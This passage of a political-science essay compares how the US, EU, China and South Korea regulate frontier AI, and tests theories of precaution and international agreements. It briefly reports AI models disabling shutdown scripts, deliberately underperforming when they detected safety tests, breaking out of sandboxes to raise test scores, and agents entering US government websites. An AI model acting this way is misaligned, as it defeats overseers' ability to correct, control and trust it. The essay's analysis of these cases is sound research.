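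The American political scientist David Vogel argued in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) that this contrast is recent. According to a summary in The Regulatory Review, American rules were usually stricter than European ones between 1960 and 1990, for example on pesticides, car exhausts and new drugs. Since about 1990, European rules have more often been stricter. Vogel thought three things had changed on each side of the Atlantic: public opinion, the preferences of political leaders, and the criteria officials used to judge policies.

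Vogel relied on prominent cases, which may be prominent because Europe and the United States disagreed about them. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, chose their cases at random. They collected 403 lists of risks from 252 publications, dropped those covering other parts of the world, and merged duplicates, which left 2,878 risks. After removing the very few that were unsuitable, they drew 100 and scored whether Europe or the United States regulated each one more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004.

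On average, they found no significant difference over the whole period, and only a modest shift towards greater European strictness after about 1990. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) break down this average in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*. For about a third of the risks, the two sides were equally strict throughout. For another 20%, one side was always stricter, the United States almost as often as Europe. Most of the others shifted towards greater relative strictness on one side, slightly more often Europe. Only 5% showed the full reversal that Vogel described. With a sample of 100, the true share in the list could plausibly be between 2% and 11%.

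Critics complained that this method focused on details and missed the overall pattern. They have a point, because a random sample counts an obscure workplace hazard as heavily as climate change. If Europe were stricter only about the few most disputed technologies, the average would hardly show it. Frontier AI is probably more like those technologies than like a typical entry on the list. The list also came mostly from American research, with more than four times as many entries about the United States as about Europe. If Americans regulate what Americans worry about, this could make the United States look stricter than it is. But the famous cases are also mixed. Wiener and colleagues found that Europe became more precautionary about modified food, toxic chemicals and climate change, and the United States about mad cow disease, fine particles in the air, smoking and terrorism.

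Both accounts count against explanations based on slow-changing national values. In Vogel's account, Europe and America switched places as the stricter regulator around 1990, much faster than Hofstede's national values are supposed to shift. Wiener and colleagues report no general difference for national values to explain. If a European aversion to risk made Europe the stricter side in 80% of the lasting differences, the chance of a split as even as eleven to nine among 20 risks would be only about one in a hundred.

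Cultural theory fits this evidence better, because Douglas and Wildavsky expected people to be selective about what they feared, and the balance between worldviews can change. The European choices look egalitarian, since all three dangers come largely from big companies. The American choices are harder to interpret, because a hierarchist might worry most about terrorism, but egalitarians would blame companies for smoking and air pollution.

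Wiener and colleagues attribute the differences to particular crises, the public's response to each one, and the politicians and agencies involved. In response to mad cow disease, for example, American authorities turned away blood donors who had spent long periods in Britain during the epidemic, although Americans were supposedly relaxed about risk. Public fear can therefore become policy, but this seems to happen one hazard at a time, so a country's record on chemicals is a poor guide to what it will do about AI.

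### What counts as proof

Officials who want to act on a fear usually have to convince others that the danger is real. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and law, has studied how they do this in different countries. Her book with Ronald Brickman and Thomas Ilgen, *Controlling Chemicals* (1985), compared the United States, Britain, France and West Germany. American regulators defended their decisions in open hearings and in court, often with numerical estimates of risk. European regulators negotiated more quietly with companies and experts. The resulting controls were often similar, so arguing publicly about a danger does not necessarily produce a stricter rule. Recent studies mostly treat the EU as one unit, as *The History of Precaution* (2014) points out, and so miss the differences between European countries.

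In *Designs on Nature* (2005), Jasanoff compared how the United States, Britain and Germany dealt with genetic engineering. She used the term "civic epistemology" for a country's established way of testing claims before acting on them. In her account, Americans tend to trust a claim that has survived a public contest between opposing experts, especially if it comes with numbers. The British rely more on people with a long record of public service, and on evidence that anyone can see. In 1990, for example, a British minister tried to show that beef was safe by offering his small daughter a burger in front of the cameras. Germans place more trust in committees that represent all the important groups and reach agreement. Two countries whose publics are equally afraid could therefore pass different laws in response to the same laboratory result.

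Frontier AI risk is difficult to prove to the standard US courts apply, because there are no past catastrophes from which to calculate the odds. In 1983 a US appeals court struck down a ban on formaldehyde foam insulation, partly because the agency had based its estimate of the cancer risk on a single experiment with rats. An agency that banned an AI model because it had misbehaved in a laboratory test could expect a similar challenge. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The burden is then on the developer to argue that the model is not dangerous.

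Jasanoff's account explains why governments can read the same safety reports and draw different conclusions, without assuming that their citizens have different values. But she described each country's habits after watching its officials argue, so her account explains decisions better than it predicts them. It does suggest that American AI regulation will depend heavily on lawsuits and measurable harm, while European regulation will depend more on which legal category a model belongs to.

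### Four governments and their publics

The table compares public attitudes toward frontier AI with government policy. South Korea is a useful fourth case because its public is keen on AI, yet it has a binding AI law.

| Government | Public mood | Binding rules on frontier AI | Other policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | among the most nervous | no general law | a voluntary pledge by companies |
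| China | among the most excited | security review and registration of public AI services | detailed guidance on loss of control |
| European Union | mixed, with France and Poland among the wariest | testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the largest models | postponement of duties for high-risk uses |
| South Korea | excited, but pessimistic about jobs | risk management for the largest models | a period without fines |

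Of the four governments compared, the United States has the most fearful public but the weakest rules, which is the opposite of what we would expect if public fear determined policy. However, a comparison of four governments proves little, because even a perfect match between the rankings of fear and strictness would occur by chance one time in 24. Events within each country are more informative.

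American federal policy reversed while public opinion hardly changed. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. In both 2023 and 2025, about half of Americans told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI. In September 2026 Trump called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax", according to The News International. Later that month he and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment to internal controls. Görgen objects in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (2026) that the companies' own boards will handle the audits, and that no public authority will receive reports or punish violations.

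Görgen also reports that three days before the pledge, OpenAI admitted its agents had got into the websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. So neither public fear nor this incident was enough to produce binding federal rules. Trump has usually explained his resistance by the need to stay ahead of China, which fits the rivalry explanation.

Other American politicians have been more responsive to public worry. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Two months later California required the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents. Public worry may have influenced the states because the White House would not act on it. But California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, when Californians were already worried,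 so public opinion alone cannot explain the timing.

The EU has the most demanding rules for frontier models. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including with adversarial attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. A code of practice that helps companies comply includes loss of control among the risks to assess. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine violators up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

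In July 2026 the EU weakened another part of the Act through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that selects job applicants, marks exams or decides who gets a loan, from August 2026 to December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. Companies had complained about the cost, and the technical standards they needed were late. The public had not obviously asked for a delay. The postponed duties concern work and everyday life, which pollsters find people worry about, while the duties for frontier models, which pollsters seldom ask about, stayed in place. If European policy closely followed public fear, one would expect the EU to keep the duties for everyday uses and postpone those for frontier models.

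South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law came into force in January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify, assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The law also promotes the AI industry, which may be why a country with an enthusiastic public passed it so readily. A government may regulate a technology to persuade people to use it, not only because they fear it.

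### Control and speed in China

China appears to be the reverse of the United States, with a public that is optimistic about AI and a government that regulates it strictly. Providers of public AI services must pass a security review and register before launch. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) argues that this strictness has little to do with the American idea of AI safety. Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank that aims to preserve America's technological lead. In Lee's account, Americans argue about how fast models should improve while nobody knows how to keep them safe. Chinese officials mainly argue about how to balance speed with control, because they want people to adopt AI quickly but fear that it will weaken the Communist Party's hold over information, data and social order.

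According to Lee, the Ministry of State Security, which handles espionage and political policing, and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates online content, favour control. The planning commission and the industry ministry favour speed and are carrying out the "AI+" initiative, which aims to raise adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. A smaller group of scientists and officials worries about frontier AI risk but has much less power. For most Chinese developers, the urgent danger is that a model will produce something politically sensitive and they will lose their business.

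The best evidence for Lee's argument is the essay on six risks that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September 2026. The table follows the Chinese summary in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a financial news report.

| Risk, in Chen's order | Whom or what Chen blames |
|---|---|
| Political security | "hostile forces" that spread deepfakes and rumours |
| Cyberattacks | American models that are good at finding software flaws, and those who could attack with such models |
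| Spying and leaks | foreign intelligence agencies, careless Chinese users and insecure open-source agents |
| Unequal development | countries that restrict exports and keep their models closed |
| Social governance | opaque algorithms, "poisoned" data and laws that lag behind |
| Warfare | the military use of AI, as in the conflict between America, Israel and Iran |

*AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Chen's essay does not mention human extinction. Chen also did not want to slow AI down. Chen called innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement", in Cowhig's translation (*2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026). Lee describes Chen's remedies as stronger Party leadership, closer monitoring and more Chinese technology.

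Chen's essay closely matches the hierarchist profile. He fears disorder, blames outsiders who hold dangerous abilities, and wants the authorities to take charge. But he also heads a security ministry, and people in that job worry about spies and saboteurs in most countries. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned in June about frontier models and cyberattacks. A fair comparison would therefore be between Chen and an American intelligence chief, not the head of an AI company. Chen would probably still differ in putting the threat to the ruling party's power first.

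Another part of the Chinese state was more concerned about loss of control. The day after Chen's essay appeared, the Cyberspace Administration released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), written by TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. The Straits Times reports that the first version, in 2024, already included the possibility that AI might one day copy itself and seek power. The committee added the principle of "preventing loss of control" in the second version, in 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, took this version as a sign of growing concern. Official concern therefore predates the American warnings of September 2026, and it grew while the Chinese public was among the world's most enthusiastic about AI.

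The 2026 version adds evidence in a box describing models that disabled a shutdown script so that they could keep working, and others that noticed a safety test and deliberately performed worse. In another case, which closely resembles OpenAI's July incident, models broke out of an isolated environment and into real computer systems to improve their test scores. The committee attributes these cases to industry reports. It recommends legal, monitoring and emergency systems that keep AI under human control at all times, and research into internationally agreed rules for catastrophic risks. But it also calls the development of AI the "first priority" and counts foreign export controls among the safety risks.

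This complicates Lee's contrast, as Lee partly acknowledges. The Cyberspace Administration is on the control side of the debate, but it also supervises the committee that warns about loss of control. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official can use it for a rogue model, a cyberattack or a protest. Lee also asks whose control Xi Jinping means when he says that AI must remain under human control. An official who wants the Party to control AI has a reason to fear a model that nobody can control, so the two concerns may reinforce each other.

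Rules on loss of control still have less legal force than rules on political content. The framework is guidance, although a Chinese law professor told the state broadcaster that regulators may use it as a benchmark, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). But regulators are paying more attention to what AI does as well as what it says. The Straits Times reports that guidelines from May 2026 require agent developers to be able to detect, interrupt and reverse improper behaviour, and to give users the final decision. China is therefore strict about AI in general but so far much less strict about frontier AI risk. Its policy contrasts less with its public's cheerful view of AI than it seems to.

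The Party's interest in the subject may be growing. In November 2026 an article in its theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could give AI goals that conflict with people's expectations and threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication. Other readers thought the article expressed only the journal's own view, and it did not call for a slowdown.

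None of these warnings seems to have started with the public. The committee wrote its framework with research institutes and companies, which is the route from experts to officials that Haas described. Chinese polls may also understate public concern about AI. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, says the Chinese debate is quiet because of "control, not consent". If Wang is right, some Chinese people have objections to AI that neither pollsters nor foreign negotiators hear. The government might still respond to these people because it fears unrest, but there would be no public argument for researchers to observe.

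### The worldview of those in office

Cultural theory can explain policy even if public fear does not drive it. Wildavsky thought policy depends on which worldviews influence a country's institutions, so officials' worldviews may matter much more than the average citizen's. On this view, the United States leaves AI companies alone because individualists run the White House, and China supervises them because hierarchists run the Communist Party. The EU's rules would come from hierarchist officials who had to satisfy egalitarians in the European Parliament.

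This is plausible, but anyone could assign these labels after reading the policies. A proper test would have to classify the people in office by something other than AI, such as their past votes and speeches on guns, vaccines and school discipline. Researchers could use coders who do not know what each politician thinks about AI, and then check three predictions. Policy should change when people with a different worldview take office, even if the public and the country's rivals stay the same. It should remain much the same while people with the same worldview are in power. And hierarchists in different countries should choose similar rules.

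The theory would be seriously weakened if policy regularly stayed the same when leaders' worldviews changed, or reversed when they hadn't changed. It would also fail if officials with the same worldview chose opposite rules in Washington and Beijing, because the country would then matter more than the worldview.

The evidence so far is mixed. Trump's repeal of Biden's order fits the theory well, since the president changed and public opinion did not. South Korea fits less well, because its law passed under a conservative president and the liberal who took office in June 2025 brought it into force on schedule. This was only a partial change of power, however, since the liberals already had a majority in parliament when the law passed. In Europe, Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when she warned of extinction in 2023 and when it proposed the postponement in 2025. Trump, who spoke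 of a hoax in September 2026, said two months later that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. A cultural theorist could answer that events had surprised both leaders, or that power had shifted among the people around them. Either answer would need evidence from before the change of policy.

Research on older hazards provides a larger test. The White House changed party four times between 1970 and 2004, yet for more than half of the 100 sampled risks, the United States and Europe either stayed equally strict or the same side stayed stricter. This suggests that changes of leadership leave most regulation alone. The evidence is indirect, because party is only a rough guide to worldview and old laws are hard to repeal. Most of the sampled risks also never became political disputes, whereas AI has, and its rules are new enough for a president to cancel them in a day. Brendon Swedlow,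 a cultural theorist who helped score the risks, and his colleagues designed the scores so that others could use them to test explanations. Researchers could classify the worldviews of American and European leaders for each of the 35 years and check whether strictness usually changed after a change of worldview in office.

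## What each view predicts for international agreements

If the worldviews of people in office shape AI policy at home, they should also affect which safety agreements a government signs and whether its successors keep them. Explanations based on national values, interests or the danger itself lead to different predictions. Each view can yield a testable prediction, but cultural theory needs the longest introduction because its supporters have their own account of how people who fear different things cooperate.

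### Why cultural theorists favour clumsy solutions

If cultural theorists are right that no worldview can survive without the others, an arrangement built on only one will alienate people who hold the rest. If governments controlled frontier AI only through binding state rules, as hierarchists would like, individualists would fight the rules in court or move their companies abroad, and egalitarians would suspect the regulators of protecting the companies. If governments relied only on voluntary company pledges, which suit individualists, nobody could stop a company from dropping its pledge once keeping it became expensive. A moratorium alone would please egalitarians, but companies would look for loopholes and defence ministries would want exemptions. Fatalists would expect any of these arrangements to fail and do little to help.

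Cultural theorists therefore expect such arrangements either to meet resistance or to survive on paper while hardly anyone behaves differently. This reasoning is about conflict within a society, but it can be extended to treaties because governments have to carry them out at home for many years. People whose worldview a treaty ignores can undermine it through lawsuits, elections or delay, even if every government wanted it at signing.

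The alternative is a clumsy solution, which gives several opposed worldviews part of what each wants. The legal scholar Michael Schapiro coined "clumsy institution" in 1988. According to a passage quoted in *Clumsy solutions to wicked problems* (2013), he wanted to escape the idea that people with contradictory definitions of a problem must choose one and reject the rest. *Clumsy solutions for a complex world* (Verweij, Douglas and colleagues, 2006) argues that each perspective contains some experience and wisdom that the others miss. A clumsy solution is therefore meant to be more than a compromise. Egalitarians may notice a danger early, individualists may find a cheap way to reduce it, and hierarchists may make somebody responsible for doing so.

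### The Rhine and the Great Lakes

The Dutch political scientist Marco Verweij studied two attempts to clean up water shared between countries. *Why Is the River Rhine Cleaner than the Great Lakes* (2000) compares the poisons that factories released into the Rhine with those that American factories released into the Great Lakes between 1970 and 1998. Verweij interviewed about a hundred people, including officials, executives and campaigners.

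The Great Lakes appeared to have better conditions for international cooperation than the Rhine. The US Clean Water Act of 1972 was stricter than any European law, and the United States and Canada negotiated their agreements with little friction. Their joint commission had about eight times the budget of its Rhine counterpart. Environmental groups sent observers to the 1987 treaty talks, and a well-organised community of scientists, of the kind Haas described, pressed for cleaner water. Verweij found no such community on the Rhine. The governments there quarrelled so badly that the Netherlands recalled its ambassador from Paris in 1979. Between 1976 and 1986 they agreed on only three substances for their "black list" of the most dangerous chemicals, although the European Commission suspected about 1,500 of being toxic.

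| | Rhine | Great Lakes, US side |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic law | permits, with environmental aims balanced against cost | permits, with a national goal of zero discharge by 1985 |
| International agreements | two conventions in 1976 that governments never put into practice, then an informal programme in 1987 | agreements in 1972 and 1978, the second aiming for the "virtual elimination" of long-lasting poisons |
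| What companies did | often went well beyond the law | mostly did what the law required, while fighting it in court |
| Fall in industrial discharges, 1988 to late 1990s | 80 to 90% for many pollutants | about 60% |

Levels of many chemicals in the Rhine had already fallen by 80 to 90% between the early 1970s and 1987. A second cut of that size would leave only 1 to 4% of the original levels.

Verweij attributed the difference to how companies, officials and campaigners dealt with one another. In the United States, they met mainly as opponents. An Environmental Protection Agency official estimated that about 90% of the agency's water regulations had faced court challenges, and companies could postpone investment while a case lasted. In Germany, the chemical industry's association taught smaller firms to purify their waste water. Bayer and Hoechst, which depended less on the stock market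 than American companies did, could risk money on new treatment methods. Company representatives also said their employees, most of whom lived near the river, wanted it clean. Pollution fees were too small to explain much of this effort. In 1995, companies in Germany's Rhine states paid about 86 million marks in fees, while the chemical companies on the river spent 1.32 billion marks on water protection.

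The evidence has weaknesses. Durfee (2002), in *When the Natural World Presents Facts to Political Theorists*, objected that lakes hold pollutants for years while a river flushes them out in weeks, that much of the Great Lakes' pollution arrives by air, and that recent inputs of polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, one group of pollutants, were the same in both places. Verweij (2002), in *Rejoinder*, replied that he had compared factory discharges, not the condition of the water. This answers the objection about air pollution, but only partly answers the one about how quickly pollutants are flushed out. American companies had to report their discharges, but European companies published nothing, so Verweij inferred theirs from tests of the river, and a large river can dilute a small discharge too much for instruments to detect. The percentages also cover somewhat different chemicals.

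Verweij had reported that by the mid-1980s the Rhine already met the 1991 standards for 18 of 22 pollutants, but he later admitted that the correct number was 14. The lower number is still good evidence that Rhine companies did more than the law required, and a separate study by Thomas Bernauer and Peter Moser reached the same conclusion.

The Rhine is less clear evidence for cultural theory. The 2000 article attributes the outcome to institutions such as courts, parliaments and business associations, while Verweij (2017), in *The remarkable restoration of the Rhine*, argues that cultural theory explains it. The failed conventions of 1976 look like the hollow, state-only agreements that cultural theorists warn about. Alongside them, governments issued permits, companies invented cleaner methods, and campaigners organised protests and sued salt mines, so at least three worldviews contributed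 to the outcome.

The Great Lakes had the same mixture, however, and gave egalitarians much more access. The Rhine commission did not start talking to environmental groups until 1996. On the Great Lakes, companies were the ones with little access. Their representatives seldom sat on the commission's advisory boards, and hostile crowds shouted them down at its meetings in 1991 and 1993. Anyone who only counted the worldviews present in 1980 could have expected the Great Lakes to produce the clumsy solution. To explain the result, a cultural theorist has to add that the opposing sides must be able to work together, and say in advance which institutions allow this.

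State rules also achieved a good deal on the Great Lakes. Companies resisted them, as cultural theory predicts, but the rules still led to a 60% reduction in about ten years.

### Kyoto and the ozone layer

Cultural theorists were early critics of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set binding limits on rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions and let them trade allowances. In *The Wrong Trousers* (2007), the historian Gwyn Prins and the anthropologist and cultural theorist Rayner argued that the protocol had wasted fifteen years. They accepted that climate change was serious, but thought a universal treaty was the wrong instrument. They argued that governments had never successfully created a world market by decree, and had used this one to look after their own industries. Russia and Ukraine could sell spare allowances, which they had only because their communist-era factories had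 closed. European governments gave companies more free permits than they needed, and the price fell from over 30 euros a tonne to 20 cents.

Prins and Rayner blamed Kyoto's design on false analogies with earlier treaties, including those on ozone and nuclear weapons. Those treaties dealt with "tame" problems, which may be complicated but have a clear end point. Climate change is "wicked", because people cannot agree on what the problem is without agreeing on what to do about it. For wicked problems they recommended many partial measures at once, or "silver buckshot", including clean energy research, adaptation to a warmer climate and trading schemes that grow from the bottom up. They also thought that talks among the ten or so largest emitters would achieve more than talks among 168 countries. Verweij (2008), in a lecture on how not to curb climate change, even claimed that Kyoto hindered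 efforts to limit it.

All 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol's first period met their targets, although nine of them did so only by buying credits. But the United States never ratified the treaty, Canada withdrew, and poorer countries had no emissions limits. The world's emissions rose steadily during the two decades that governments spent negotiating binding rules (Falkner, 2016).

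The ozone agreements are a harder case for cultural theorists. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set binding limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases from fridges and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Governments later tightened the limits into a ban, and the layer is recovering. Prins and Rayner have a reasonable explanation, which is that a few multinational companies made the gases and expected to have substitutes ready, and that satellite images of the hole over Antarctica convinced the public.

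Critics can object that cultural theorists recognise a clumsy solution only once it has succeeded. Kyoto combined state targets with a market and required rich countries to act first, so it had something for hierarchists, individualists and egalitarians. If it had worked, cultural theorists could have cited it as a clumsy solution. If the Montreal Protocol had failed, they might have said it reflected a single worldview. Since it succeeded, they could point to the industry experts on its technical panels, the campaigns against spray cans and the fund that helps poorer countries comply as evidence of clumsiness. The distinction between tame and wicked problems can also become an excuse if people call a problem tame because a treaty solved it.

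Cultural theorists can meet this objection only by classifying agreements before they know the results. Ney and Verweij (2015), in *Messy institutions for wicked problems*, take a step in this direction by asking which ways of organising discussion tend to generate clumsy solutions. Researchers could also have coders read the texts of old agreements, with the names and outcomes removed, and score how much weight each worldview gets. If the mixed agreements lasted longer, the theory would have passed a real test.

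Counting the producers and checking for substitutes could show in advance how tame a problem is. By these measures, frontier AI is less tame than CFCs but tamer than carbon dioxide. Only a few companies in a few countries build the most capable models, which should make binding rules easier. But nobody has a substitute that offers the same benefits without the danger, and a company can put a model online for anyone to copy. Governments also want the models for their armed forces, which makes limits harder to agree on.

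### From declarations to inspections

Predictions about safety agreements have to specify how demanding the agreement is, because states often sign declarations but refuse inspections. The table sets out four levels of agreement, ordered by how demanding they are.

| Rung | What a state promises | What it gives up | How others could detect a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | to recognise a danger or follow a principle | almost nothing | rarely possible, because the promise is vague |
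| Information channel | to report incidents and answer questions | some secrecy | they discover an incident that it did not report |
| Shared testing standards | to test models in agreed ways before release | some speed and some freedom to choose its own tests | they repeat the tests on the released model |
| Binding limits with verification | not to build or release certain models, and to admit inspectors | a possible lead over rivals, and much secrecy | they inspect data centres and records of chip use |

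In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom defined the depth of an agreement as how far states depart from what they would have done without it. Perfect compliance may mean very little by this measure, because a state that promises to run tests it already runs will keep its word, whatever its culture or interests. A fair comparison of how long agreements last must therefore use agreements of similar depth, or declarations will always appear the most durable.

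### One prediction from each view

Cultural theory predicts that agreements combining several worldviews will outlast those built on one, and that a state's position on agreements, like its policy at home, will flip when people with a different worldview take office. Climate policy offers some support. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own target and reports on its progress. The United States joined under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again after Trump's return. The agreement survived these changes, and *The Paris Agreement's weakness is also its strength* (Browne, 2025) attributes the Kyoto Protocol's failure largely to penalties that Paris lacks. But an agreement can also last because it requires little of its members. Kyoto fits the second prediction less well. In July 1997, months before governments finished negotiating it, the US Senate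 voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that spared developing countries new limits or seriously harmed the American economy. Senators of every worldview presumably took part in that vote.

National values change slowly, so countries that share values should stay grouped together from one agreement to the next. If uncertainty avoidance makes people want clear rules, high-scoring countries such as Japan and South Korea should also accept binding limits sooner than lower-scoring ones such as the United States and Denmark. Some evidence already counts against this second prediction. In the ten-country European survey, uncertainty-avoiding publics did not favour government action on AI. In climate policy, Japan refused a new binding target when Kyoto's first period ended, while Denmark accepted one. Cooperation on the Rhine is another reason for caution about predicting from national values.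 Verweij considered the Swiss as suspicious of central government as Americans are, yet Swiss companies and officials cooperated on clean water.

On the interests view, states agree when agreement costs them no relative advantage. The political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed the idea in a formula in 1988:

*U* = *V* − *k* × (*W* − *V*)

A state values an agreement at *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its rival's gain, and *k* is how much it minds the difference. Suppose an agreement is worth 3 to one state and 5 to its rival. If the first state's *k* is 1, it values the agreement at 3 − 2 = 1 and signs. If its *k* is 2, the value is 3 − 4 = −1 and it refuses, even though signing would leave it better off in absolute terms. If both states gain 3, *k* makes no difference. This view therefore predicts that rivals in a security dilemma will agree first on measures against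 dangers that threaten both equally, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen. They will resist limits on their most capable models until both would lose about the same from those limits. The view also predicts that a change of government will make little difference, because the new government inherits the same rival.

If the danger itself drives policy, deeper agreements should follow visible incidents and findings that experts in several countries share. There are encouraging precedents. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and governments adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. In November 1986, a fire at a Sandoz warehouse in Basel spilled chemicals into the Rhine, killing fish and closing waterworks. Governments along the river had quarrelled for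 a decade, but they adopted a joint programme in 1987. Bernauer and Moser found, however, that the programme played no substantial part in the river's clean-up, most of which had already happened.

The hotline and the Chernobyl convention are both information channels, the second rung of the ladder, so incidents may lead states to share warnings more readily than to accept limits. Shared expert findings also have a mixed record. They helped tighten the ozone rules, but between 1997 and 2015 governments moved from Kyoto's binding targets to voluntary ones even as climate scientists became more certain.

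| View | Prediction for safety agreements | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural theory | On the same rung, agreements that give several worldviews a role last longer, and a state changes position when a different worldview takes office | Agreements built on one worldview last just as long, or states keep their positions through such changes of office |
| National values | The same countries stay together from one agreement to the next, and those high in uncertainty avoidance accept binding rules first | Countries change sides within a few years, or low-scoring countries accept binding rules first |
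| Interests | States agree where neither rival loses ground, whoever is in office | A leading state accepts limits that cost it more than its rival, with nothing in return |
| The danger itself | States climb the ladder within about two years of a serious incident or a shared expert finding | States accept that an incident was serious and do nothing, or climb just as often in quiet years |

Researchers have to guard against adjusting each prediction afterwards to fit the results. They have to classify leaders without using their AI policies, and decide what counts as a serious incident before they look for agreements. They also have to estimate in advance how much ground each state would lose relative to others, or any refusal will seem to prove that a state expected to lose ground.

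A joint declaration would be weak evidence for any of the views, since all four are consistent with states making promises that commit them to little. Cases where the views predict different outcomes would be better evidence. If a new president reverses a country's position while its rival and the technology stay the same, that would favor cultural theory over the interests view. If hierarchists, individualists and egalitarians all come to want the same agreement after an accident, the danger itself would be a better explanation than culture, because cultural theory predicts that they would keep demanding different remedies and blaming different people.

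### An AI testing standard as a clumsy solution

Cultural theorists might recommend something like this hypothetical standard for testing frontier models before release. Its government role would suit hierarchists. Governments would agree on which dangers to test for, such as help with making pathogens or attempts to escape human control, and would accredit the testers. They could also delay the release of a model that failed.

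Companies would decide how to make a model safe enough to pass, and could choose among competing testers. A tester that repeatedly passed dangerous models would lose its accreditation, so testers would gain little by being lenient. Individualists would get competition and a choice of methods, but companies could not release a model first and deal with the harm later.

A public panel of independent scientists, campaign groups and citizens would see the results and could demand a second test, and the company would have to answer the panel's objections publicly. Egalitarians would not get a moratorium, but they could force a delay when they had evidence of danger. Drawing lots to decide which models face a surprise inspection could appeal to fatalists, who trust nobody's judgement. Christopher Hood, a British scholar who applied cultural theory to public administration, associated fatalism with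 this kind of control, which he called "contrived randomness".

Between countries, each government would test its own companies' models and accept foreign results if its experts could repeat a sample of them. Nobody would have to hand over a model's inner workings. This would put the standard on the third rung, and rivals might accept it because it would take each of them a similar amount of time. Their willingness to sign would fit both the interests view and cultural theory, so researchers would need to compare the standard with one that was equally burdensome but left out the companies or the public. Cultural theory predicts that the version including both would survive more changes of government.

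The cases of the Rhine and the Great Lakes suggest that how the panel worked would matter more than how many groups had a seat on it. If the panel could act only by suing, companies might do the legal minimum and spend their money on lawyers. A technical association that helped smaller developers pass the tests, as the German chemical industry's association did with waste water, might achieve more.

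Even a popular standard could fail to prevent a disaster. It would not cover models that a company uses only internally, and a model might detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability. Governments, companies and campaigners could also settle on a pass mark that was too low, and cultural theory offers no way to calculate the right one.

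## The AI agreements of 2023 to 2026 as a test of the four views

Governments have not agreed on any testing standard of this kind. Between November 2023 and November 2026 they produced several declarations, a human rights treaty, a United Nations panel and a channel for reporting incidents, but no limits on the most capable models. The four views can still be tested against this record, mainly because the United States kept changing its position. It signed a declaration on frontier AI in 2023, refused to sign another in 2025 and made a deal with China in 2026.

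### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration recognising that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether accidental or deliberate. They agreed to study the danger together, which led to the International AI Safety Report. The declaration is on the lowest rung of the ladder, because no signatory had to change anything it was doing. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed that governments should have a role in testing new models before release.

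At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU promised to work out how dangerous a model would have to be before its risks counted as severe. China attended but did not sign. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, separately promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below a level they had set themselves. Ten countries and the EU also agreed to connect their testing institutes. This network came closest to the third rung, since its members have tested models together, but no government promised the others that it would test every frontier model. The network survived Trump's return to office, though its members later dropped "safety" from its name.

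The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first legally binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. China had taken no part in the negotiations. Countries that ratify the treaty must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must report to one another on how they do so, but they may exempt national security. The treaty does not limit models or provide for inspectors, so it belongs on the second rung, with the information channels, even though it is legally binding.

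American and Chinese officials also held a first bilateral meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but reached no agreement. That November, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

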